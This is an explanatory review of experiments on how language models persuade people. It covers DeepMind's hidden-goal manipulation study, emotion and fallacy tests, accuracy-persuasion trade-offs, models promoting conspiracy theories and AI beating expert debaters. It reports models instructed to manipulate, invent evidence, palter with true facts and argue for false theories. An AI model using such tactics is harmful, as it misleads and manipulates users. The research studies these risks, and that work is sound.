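Skills4Good AI reports that all 132 challenges led to escalation and none to a correction. A result with no exceptions is surprising, and it may depend on what the coders counted as escalation. The consultants also chose which answers to challenge, and probably chose the weakest ones. A fairer test of whether challenges cause escalation would be to challenge randomly selected answers and compare the replies with what the model writes when a user just asks it to continue.

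The study concerns one model from 2023, and other models can fail in the opposite way. University of Arizona News (2026), in *Study*, reports that generative AI gave way to arguments from misinformed users in research that assessed seven models. A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure is no more trustworthy than one that defends a wrong answer, although it would look better on a count of persuasion techniques.

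In the audit of everyday conversations, models used much the same techniques whether the simulated user was argumentative or friendly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the consultant study, because nearly every reply already had a technique and the judge could name no more than three, so the audit could easily have missed an escalation. A better study would record the techniques used, whether each challenge was correct, and whether the model changed its conclusion, so that researchers could distinguish a sound defence of a correct answer from rhetoric in defence of a wrong one.

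## Do exaggeration, emotion and manipulative cues change minds?

Labelling the techniques in a reply does not show whether the reply persuaded anyone. Akbulut and colleagues measured both the techniques and their effects in a study of 10,101 people for Google DeepMind. In conversations about public policy, their model used manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of its replies when they told it to manipulate people, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a goal. Yet the people it talked to changed their beliefs and behaviour about equally often under both instructions.

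Other researchers have rewritten arguments to make them more emotional, allowed a model to invent evidence, or looked for strategies associated with larger attitude changes. Emotion has had small and inconsistent effects on how convincing an argument seems, though it may make bad reasoning harder to spot. The effect of exaggeration is much less clear because these experiments all changed other things at the same time.

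### The Google DeepMind experiment

The researchers ran nine studies, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups of about equal size:

- **Told to manipulate.** Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which had instructions to use specific manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy.
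- **Goal only.** Participants talked to the same model, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- **Cards.** Participants turned over cards with one-sided arguments and never used the model.

One of the British policies was police use of live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum (£1,000, $1,000 or 100,000 rupees) between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional food supplements. One pair was a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but often causes grogginess and a slower tablet with few side effects.

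A participant who started on the model's side, or exactly in the middle, counted as having a strengthened belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. A participant who started on the opposite side counted as having a flipped belief if they crossed the midpoint. These yes-or-no measures discard much of the detail, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 49 does not.

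Participants then had two chances to act. They could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, or ask to see a financial adviser and invest a bonus in the funds they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups did not exist either, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

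### Reading the odds ratios

The main results are odds ratios, which compare each group that used the model with the group that saw the cards. In the finance studies, 99 people in the card group strengthened their belief and 489 did not, so the odds were 99/489, or 0.20. In the group whose model was instructed to manipulate, 316 people strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96.

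odds ratio = (316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

An odds ratio of 1 means the model and the cards did equally well. As with the research summaries, the odds ratio is larger than the proportional change in the share of people, which rose from 17 to 49 per cent.

| Outcome | Goal only | Told to manipulate | Significant difference between the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 1.39 | 1.46 | No |
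| Policy: belief flipped | 1.83 | 2.10 | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 1.25 | 1.34 | No |
| Policy: donated | 1.25 | 1.25 | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 3.53 | 4.76 | Yes |
| Finance: belief flipped | 3.05 | 3.44 | No |
| Finance: asked for advice | 1.16 | 1.20 | No |
| Finance: invested bonus | 1.38 | 1.52 | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 0.73 | 1.04 | Yes |
| Health: belief flipped | 0.79 | 1.42 | Yes |
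| Health: asked for advice | 1.05 | 1.07 | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 1.02 | 1.16 | No |

On policy and finance, the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, whichever instruction it was given. Its effect on behaviour was weaker. More people signed the petition and invested their bonus, but the results for donations, financial advice and both health behaviours are compatible with no effect. Investing the bonus is an ambiguous measure, because people may have invested only because they felt confident in their choice of funds, whether or not the model had recommended it.

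The ratio for finance is high partly because the cards were less persuasive on that subject. Among people whose model had instructions to manipulate, 49 per cent strengthened their belief about finance, compared with 56 per cent for policy and 59 per cent for health. Finance has the highest ratio only because the cards persuaded so few people there, whereas they strengthened belief in 47 per cent of cases for policy and 58 per cent for health.

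The health cards imitated customer reviews, with headlines such as "A total lifesaver", while the policy cards read more like briefing papers. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the reviews may have appealed more to participants. If so, exaggerated praise could be part of the reason, but the topics and the choices differed too. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health than about policy or finance.

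Indian participants' results differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to act on health and policy, for example, but strengthened their beliefs less often. A manipulation score from one country therefore does not reliably predict the score in another.

### More cues, similar results

An LLM judge looked for eight cues in the model's replies: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers had validated the judge only on policy conversations, so they measured cues only in those. The share of replies with a cue more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly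 between the two versions of the model.

The extra cues may still have had a modest effect. In all twelve comparisons, the estimates were higher for the model told to manipulate, although for donations the difference was a single donor. About 49 per cent of policy opponents flipped when the model had those instructions, compared with 46 per cent when it had only a goal. Given the number of participants, the true difference could be roughly anywhere from 3 points in favour of the goal-only version to 9 points in favour of the manipulative one, so a large advantage for manipulation is unlikely.

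The two prompts may also have differed in more than the cues, because the goal-only version was instructed not to deceive. If the manipulative version made up more facts as a result, that could explain part of its small lead.

Participants hardly seemed to mind the manipulative cues. They gave the two versions average scores of 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5 for helpfulness in policy conversations, and rated the manipulative one only slightly less balanced.

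The cue rates are uncertain. The judge was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples but only 57 per cent of a harder set. On a small sample of the harder cases, its agreement with experts (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15, while experts and ordinary raters agreed no better than chance. These errors probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent, but they make it hard to be sure which cue a given reply contained.

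### Fear, guilt, blame and doubt

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations with a particular cue were more likely to end in a changed belief. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. Maligning an outside group and casting doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more. No cue correlated significantly with behaviour.

These correlations don't establish that fear is ineffective or that blame persuades people, because they don't adjust for differences between the people in the conversations, and the model chose its words partly in response to what people said. Suppose the model talks to 100 stubborn people and 100 open-minded ones, and uses fear mostly when someone resists. Even if fear had no effect on anyone, it would be correlated with less persuasion because the model would use it more often with stubborn people.

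| | Model used fear | Model did not use fear |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn people | 60, of whom 6 changed their minds | 40, of whom 4 changed their minds |
| Open-minded people | 20, of whom 10 changed their minds | 80, of whom 40 changed their minds |
| Everyone | 80, of whom 16 (20%) changed their minds | 120, of whom 44 (37%) changed their minds |

In each row, the same proportion of people changed their minds whether or not the argument used fear. When the rows are combined, fear appears to cut persuasion almost in half, because the model used it more often on the people who were hardest to persuade.

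There is some evidence that the use of cues depends on the other speaker. The manipulative version used a cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies to real participants, and in 64.5 per cent when language models played the participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated people behave differently from real ones.

The topic could create a misleading correlation in the same way. A debate about facial recognition gives a model more opportunities to cast doubt on institutions than a debate about railways, and people may also be easier to persuade about it. Correlations could also arise by chance, since eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 of them. To find out what each cue does, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by telling the model to appeal to guilt in one group and not in another.

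Exaggeration is part of the definitions of at least two of the eight cues, though it was not a cue itself. An appeal to fear means exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. Maligning includes scapegoating, which overstates one group's role in a problem and plays down other causes. These two cues had opposite correlations with belief change, so the study does not indicate whether exaggeration makes an argument more or less persuasive.

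Google DeepMind already uses this kind of test on its own products. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as a risk, and the 2026 paper describes the methods in more detail. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, still lists manipulation as a form of misuse. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company will extend the research to audio, video and images, and that it needs to do more work to understand which tactics lead to harm.

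### The same argument with more or less emotion

Researchers can keep a model from adapting to its listener by giving people fixed texts. For *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument with less emotion and the unemotional one with more.

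At least five people judged which argument in each pair was more convincing. They compared the two originals, then versions of the pair in which GPT-4o had rewritten one or both arguments. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because they might then have chosen based on whether they thought emotion belongs in an argument.

In 54 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the arguments, the change in emotion left the judgement the same. Where it did make a difference, the direction depended on the source:

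- In parliamentary debates, the more emotional version gained more often than it lost, by an average of 8 percentage points.
- In arguments from an online debating site, gains and losses were about equal, at 18 per cent each.
- In a set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, emotion hurt in 30 per cent of cases and helped in 14 per cent. Chen and Eger suggest that many of these topics called for factual evidence.

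The balance between gains and losses is more informative than the total number of changes. Some judgements would probably have changed even if the emotion had stayed the same, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. The study had no rewrites that left the emotion alone, so it couldn't measure how often this happened. If GPT-4o simply improved every text it rewrote, emotion would look helpful in the texts where GPT-4o added it and harmful in those where GPT-4o removed it, so the two errors would tend to cancel out.

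Other raters gave the rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the original content, where 4 means the same claims with minor differences, so the study mainly tests emotional wording. But raters could count changing "many refugees" to "a flood of refugees" as a minor difference, even though it inflates the claim. Chen and Eger also did not separate justified emotions from unjustified ones, and they asked which argument seemed convincing rather than whether anyone had changed their mind.

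The researchers also asked 11 language models to make the same judgements. The models' answers followed a similar overall pattern to the human ones, but on individual cases they were little better than guesses. An LLM judge would therefore have been a poor substitute for the human readers.

### Emotion and flawed reasoning

An emotional appeal could also distract readers from a mistake in an argument. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 short arguments from educational websites about fallacies. Each contained one of five faults, such as generalising from too few cases or arguing in a circle. Four language models produced 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story or a vivid mental image, or by substituting loaded words.

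One of the original arguments is the circular claim that being overweight shortens people's lives because it is unhealthy. The emotional version adds "sadly", "heartbreakingly" and "tragically" but has the same faulty reasoning.

Three people read each argument, named the fallacy if they saw one, and rated how convincing the argument was. Emotional wording lowered their F1 score for naming the fallacy from 0.563 to an average of about 0.48, a relative fall of 14.5 per cent. The share of arguments they considered fallacious fell from about 91 to 86 per cent. Yet they rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

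| Version | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness (0 = average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| With a mental image | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| With loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| With a personal story | 0.468 | 0.096 |

Loaded words made fallacies harder to identify and made the arguments slightly less convincing. Readers can apparently find an argument less convincing without being able to tell what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words hide a fallacy better than mental images do because they are spread through the original sentence, while an image or a story is usually added in a separate sentence that leaves the original unchanged.

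Readers rated 59 per cent of the texts "not convincing at all", so convincingness ratings had little room to fall. The set also contained no sound arguments. If emotional wording only makes readers more reluctant to call any argument fallacious, they might judge sound arguments more accurately and fallacious ones less accurately, but this study could measure only the decline.

People who reported feeling fear or sadness were worst at naming the fallacy and among the most convinced. People who felt enjoyment were also more convinced but did best at naming it. These comparisons have the same weakness as the DeepMind correlations, because the researchers could not assign feelings at random. A reader may feel afraid, for example, because an argument about a danger convinced them. In an earlier test, human raters saw a different emotion from the one the model was supposed to express in 74 per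 cent of cases.

Some of the loaded words also changed the claims. In one argument, a model described people who "don't like" K-pop as people who "hate" it. "Hate" is more emotional, but it also exaggerates, so the results for loaded words combine the effects of emotional language and exaggeration.

### Permission to invent facts

Carrasco-Farré later analysed arguments from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2024. The experiment compared four prompts, including a deceptive one that let the model make up facts and sources. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated it again. The 3,832 participants included people who wrote arguments for comparison.

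The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. Logical reasoning and evidence, even inaccurate evidence, worked better than rhetorical and emotional language. Anthropic concluded that people may not always check the information they read.

The result fits the idea that readers respond to apparent evidence more than to tone, but it is weak evidence about exaggeration, because a model allowed to invent a statistic might make up a survey, inflate a real figure or do neither. Only three people rated each argument, the ranking of the prompts varied between models, and participants may have reported a change of mind because they thought the researchers wanted one. To check for careless answers, the researchers included arguments that disputed plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these hardly changed the average rating.

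A larger experiment did not find the same advantage for dishonesty. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* reports that when Hackenburg and colleagues told models in 2025 to persuade people regardless of the truth, the models did not become more persuasive. These models held conversations, while Anthropic's wrote single arguments, and telling a model to disregard the truth may not produce the same text as letting it invent sources. The 2024 result is therefore best treated as an early finding about older models.

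### Strategies in political conversations

Two large studies of political persuasion examined which strategies models chose on their own. Lin and colleagues ran experiments during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland, and used automated labels for 27 strategies. Stafford reports that in the US experiment the models relied most on politeness and on facts and evidence. The researchers had prompted the models to make a respectful case based on arguments, so this result partly shows that the models followed instructions.

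Lin and colleagues also stopped some models from using facts, which made them less persuasive. This is better evidence than a count of strategies, because the researchers controlled whether the models could use facts. However, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. A model that can't mention any facts about a candidate may sound evasive or confused, and it might be less persuasive for that reason.

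Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on 19,145 people in the US in August and November 2025. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage and about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the November experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view. The share of participants who ended up on the model's side was 12 percentage points higher with Grok 4, and 19 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5, than among people who had no such conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were in between.

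To find out how the models persuaded people, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini small batches of conversations and asked it to suggest why some models and prompts were more persuasive than others. They reduced its suggestions to ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy, and the researchers compared the ratings with how far people had moved on a five-point scale of support.

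| Strategy | Change in attitude for each extra point on the rating |
|---|---|
| Urging the user to act, for example by signing a petition | +0.38 |
| Citing sources, evidence and numbers | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Admitting uncertainty or trade-offs | −0.12 |
| Challenging or rebutting the user | −0.33 |

Demanding action, avoiding arguments and never admitting a doubt are associated with more persuasion, but they may not cause it. A model is likely to suggest signing a petition once the user has started to agree, and it has more to rebut when the user keeps objecting. In both cases, the user's attitude would affect the model's strategy instead of the other way round. The researchers make the same point and describe the figures as associations only. The figures barely changed when the researchers allowed for differences between models and prompts, but this adjustment doesn't account for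 differences between users.

The result for uncertainty is the most relevant to exaggeration, since one way to exaggerate is to sound more certain than the facts allow. If hedging weakens an argument, a model could be more persuasive by leaving out honest doubts. But hedging may not be what makes these arguments less persuasive, because a model may hedge more when a well-informed user raises a good objection, and such users are probably hard to persuade. When a person checked a sample of the ratings, those for hedging were among the least reliable.

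### How to test exaggeration on its own

None of the experiments above varies only how much an argument exaggerates. An experiment could do this by using the four combinations from the Mill Road example, in which the facts are either accurate or distorted and the wording is either calm or emotional.

A language model would first write an accurate, calm argument about each of perhaps 40 local disputes with a public record, such as the number of collisions on a road. It would then write three more versions of about the same length. One would add emotion and keep the facts, one would inflate a single important fact in calm language, and one would do both. People with access to the record would check that nothing else had changed. The study would need many disputes because, as O'Keefe and Hoeken found for other choices about how to write a message, a change that makes one message more persuasive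 can easily make another less so.

Each reader would see one randomly chosen version, and a control group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would give their view of the policy before and after reading. The researchers would also ask a factual question, such as how many people the collisions injured, to find out whether readers had believed the exaggeration or corrected for it, as they do with hyperbole.

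Suppose the four versions raised support by these invented amounts, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with the control group.

| | Calm | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 5 | 6 |
| **Exaggerated** | 8 | 12 |

Exaggeration adds 3 points to the calm argument and 6 to the emotional one, for an average effect of 4.5. Emotion adds 1 point to the accurate argument and 4 to the exaggerated one, for an average effect of 2.5. Exaggeration adds 3 more points when the argument is emotional, which would suggest that the two techniques together are more effective than the sum of their separate effects.

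Such an experiment would need about 780 readers for each version, or 3,100 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points. This assumes that readers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for their earlier views. Detecting an extra effect of 2 points from the combination would require four times as many readers. Both numbers would be higher if the effect varied a lot between disputes.

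After the second answer, the researchers would show everyone the true record and ask about the policy once more. If support among people who had read the exaggeration fell to the level among those who had read the accurate version, the false fact was probably responsible for the difference. If it stayed higher, the exaggeration would have an effect that the correction didn't remove. This step would also ensure that nobody left with a false belief about a real road.

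The design is harder to use in a conversation, because the model can adapt to each person and may not exaggerate when told to. Researchers could still assign the instructions at random, but they would have to compare the full groups, including people whose model didn't follow its instruction. Comparing only the conversations where the model did exaggerate would have the same problem as the DeepMind correlations, since the model might exaggerate most to the people who are hardest to convince.

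## Does greater persuasiveness come at the cost of accuracy?

Greater persuasiveness often comes at the cost of accuracy, but not always. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models and found that several ways of making them more persuasive also raised the share of their claims that were false. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it detectably more persuasive, and larger models could be both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones. The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of its persuasiveness.

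### Turning a conversation into claims

To measure accuracy, researchers usually have one language model list the factual claims in a reply and another check each claim against the web. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the list. They told it to leave out common knowledge and to keep any place, date, source or qualification that affected a claim's meaning, so that a checker could understand the claim without seeing the conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate.

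Two professional fact-checkers repeated both steps on 198 messages. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84. But the researchers had chosen messages that ranged evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, and a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. All 198 also came from a single version of GPT-4o.

The number of claims depends on how finely the first model divides a sentence. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could count as one claim or two. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that the sentence also implies that California exists, so there is no clear point at which to stop dividing. Claim counts are therefore comparable only when the same system produced them.

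### What claim checking misses

Such a system would probably extract the collision figure and the stopping distances from the Mill Road argument, and skip "death trap" as rhetoric. Both extracted claims are accurate, so the argument could score highly even though it leaves out that nobody was hurt.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a limit of these methods. A claim can follow soundly from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. Dividing a text into separate claims can also keep each one true but lose what they imply together. The methods do much better on arithmetic, and one system that compares financial claims with companies' filed data accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. Such methods should catch a model that reports a 0.3 per cent fall as 3 per cent much more easily than one that reports the right figure as a sign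 of collapse.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested a related weakness. They had GPT-4o-mini divide 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and retell the events in a different order. In one original summary, a man is violent, and then his partner leaves him and goes out with someone else. The reordered version makes it seem that he became violent because she went out with someone else.

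FactScore, which checks one small fact at a time, scored 0.50 at telling the true summaries from the misleading ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.64 when it judged the whole text at once. Zheng and colleagues improved on the existing fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events, but this check would not catch a fact that is in the right place but out of proportion.

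### Nineteen models and 466,769 claims

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments included 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, which brings the participant total to 76,977. The models argued for 707 positions and made 466,769 checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations.

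The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen before arguing. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

They explain this result by information density, which they define as the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. This is a count rather than a rate, so a longer conversation can have a higher density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few instructions, its uncertainty interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

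Post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. The most successful method used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The conversational model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. Training models only to imitate successful conversations had little effect on persuasiveness but made them more accurate.

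| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a reward model to Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training Llama models on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to invent facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

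The instruction to provide facts also reduced accuracy in the most persuasive models. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Across all models and instructions, 81 per cent of claims were accurate.

To estimate the effect of combining every advantage, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. People in these 500 conversations therefore received more accurate claims (about 16, compared with 5) as well as more inaccurate ones (about 7, compared with 1).

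Model size is an exception to the trade-off. Among models the researchers trained in the same way for conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Commercial models did not follow this pattern. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

More recent models may make even more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 claims per message on 60 of the same issues, almost three times the 2025 average of 0.70. The 2025 average covers many models and instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to the newer model.

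### Does falsehood itself persuade?

Accuracy could fall as persuasion rises even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. A model that has to produce 25 claims instead of 10 may run out of facts it can state reliably and add claims that are more likely to be wrong. The extra claims would then make the model more persuasive, and the errors would be a by-product.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the largest Llama model to invent facts, and this made it no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. A change this small would hardly affect the result even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones.

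Across all the experimental conditions, a larger number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. This suggests that a false claim adds no more to an argument's persuasiveness than a true one, though it may add less.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A stronger test is to have models argue for conclusions that are mostly false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails, and a model argued for or against it. An automated check rated 91 per cent of the theories false. The model's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment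 except the third.

The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column covers specific claims in support of the theory. Claims that scored below 40 out of 100 count as false.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
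| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

In the first two experiments, the models were about as persuasive when they argued for a theory as when they argued against one. However, standard GPT-4o made false claims five times as often when it argued for a theory (22.8 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent). Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative.

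Arguing for the truth produced large changes in belief more often, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, belief shifted by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. Arguments for a theory more often produced a small increase in belief.

Among the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims in support of the theories and was the most persuasive, while Gemini made the most false claims and was the least persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that a higher share of false claims makes an argument more persuasive.

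### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. Its arguments against theories stayed about as persuasive as before.

Part of this drop came from the model changing sides. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of what it had been. By these figures, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the overall drop, and the model changing sides accounts for the rest.

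Accurate claims can support a false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. A model can palter by stressing suspicious details, leaving out context, or putting two facts side by side so that one seems to explain the other.

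GPT-5.2, tested in the fourth experiment, behaved much like a model with the accuracy instruction, although its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. It promoted the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. It refused in 16 per cent and argued against the theory in 63 per cent, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. The other three models promoted the theories in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations, so capable models do not all behave like GPT-5.2, and the behaviour depends on choices developers make.

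The increase in belief could also be reversed. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. The second conversation also tried to persuade people against the theory, so it probably did more than undo the effect of the false evidence.

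In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The arguments against theories cut the share who would post in favour by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against by 22. The arguments for theories had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and by 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

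Differences in belief can't explain this gap, because belief moved about equally in both directions. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where a false claim could damage their reputation. However, nobody published anything, so the result is about intentions.

### Debaters and canvassers

If the number of claims matters so much, a model should have a large advantage over people, who type more slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked to an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

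On ten UK policy questions, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers moved it by 6.9. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limit also made the replies shorter and slower.

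Coaching led the debaters to make only 1.6 more claims per conversation. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, that would add about half a point. The measured gain of one point was not statistically significant, which is consistent with an effect that small.

The number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion between 13 groups of persuaders, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Groups that make more claims usually make more accurate ones too, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. The participants' ratings are more direct evidence. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

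The researchers also counted words that express conviction. The models used fewer intensifying words (such as "completely") than the human persuaders did, although they also hedged less. The models' advantage did not shrink when the researchers controlled for these differences. The models were instructed to persuade by providing information, so they may write differently without that instruction. But the result shows that a model can beat expert persuaders without sounding more extreme than they do.

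In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

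### Evidence, or claims that nobody can check?

These results could mean that models persuade people with good evidence, or with statements that look like evidence and that nobody can check during a conversation.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best support for the first explanation. The researchers had a model argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The full version lowered belief by 10.9 points. A version that tried to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments lowered it by only 3.8 points. A version told to inform people rather than persuade them did as well as the full version.

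They also found that replies half as long, with a third fewer claims, were no less persuasive. This doesn't rule out that the number of claims matters. The shorter conversations contained only about eight fewer claims, which at 0.3 points each would reduce the effect by about 2.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. In its experiment, people were asked difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and a model then argued for one of two answers. When people never learned the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one that was always right 38 per cent. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was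 always wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 67 per cent.

People in an earlier test had answered only 47 per cent of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing, so people had little knowledge to check the model's claims against. True arguments had an advantage only among people who were already very confident of their answer. The second explanation therefore fits best when a subject is unfamiliar, as the details of a policy or a conspiracy theory often are, because people respond to evidence but may not be able to tell whether it is real.

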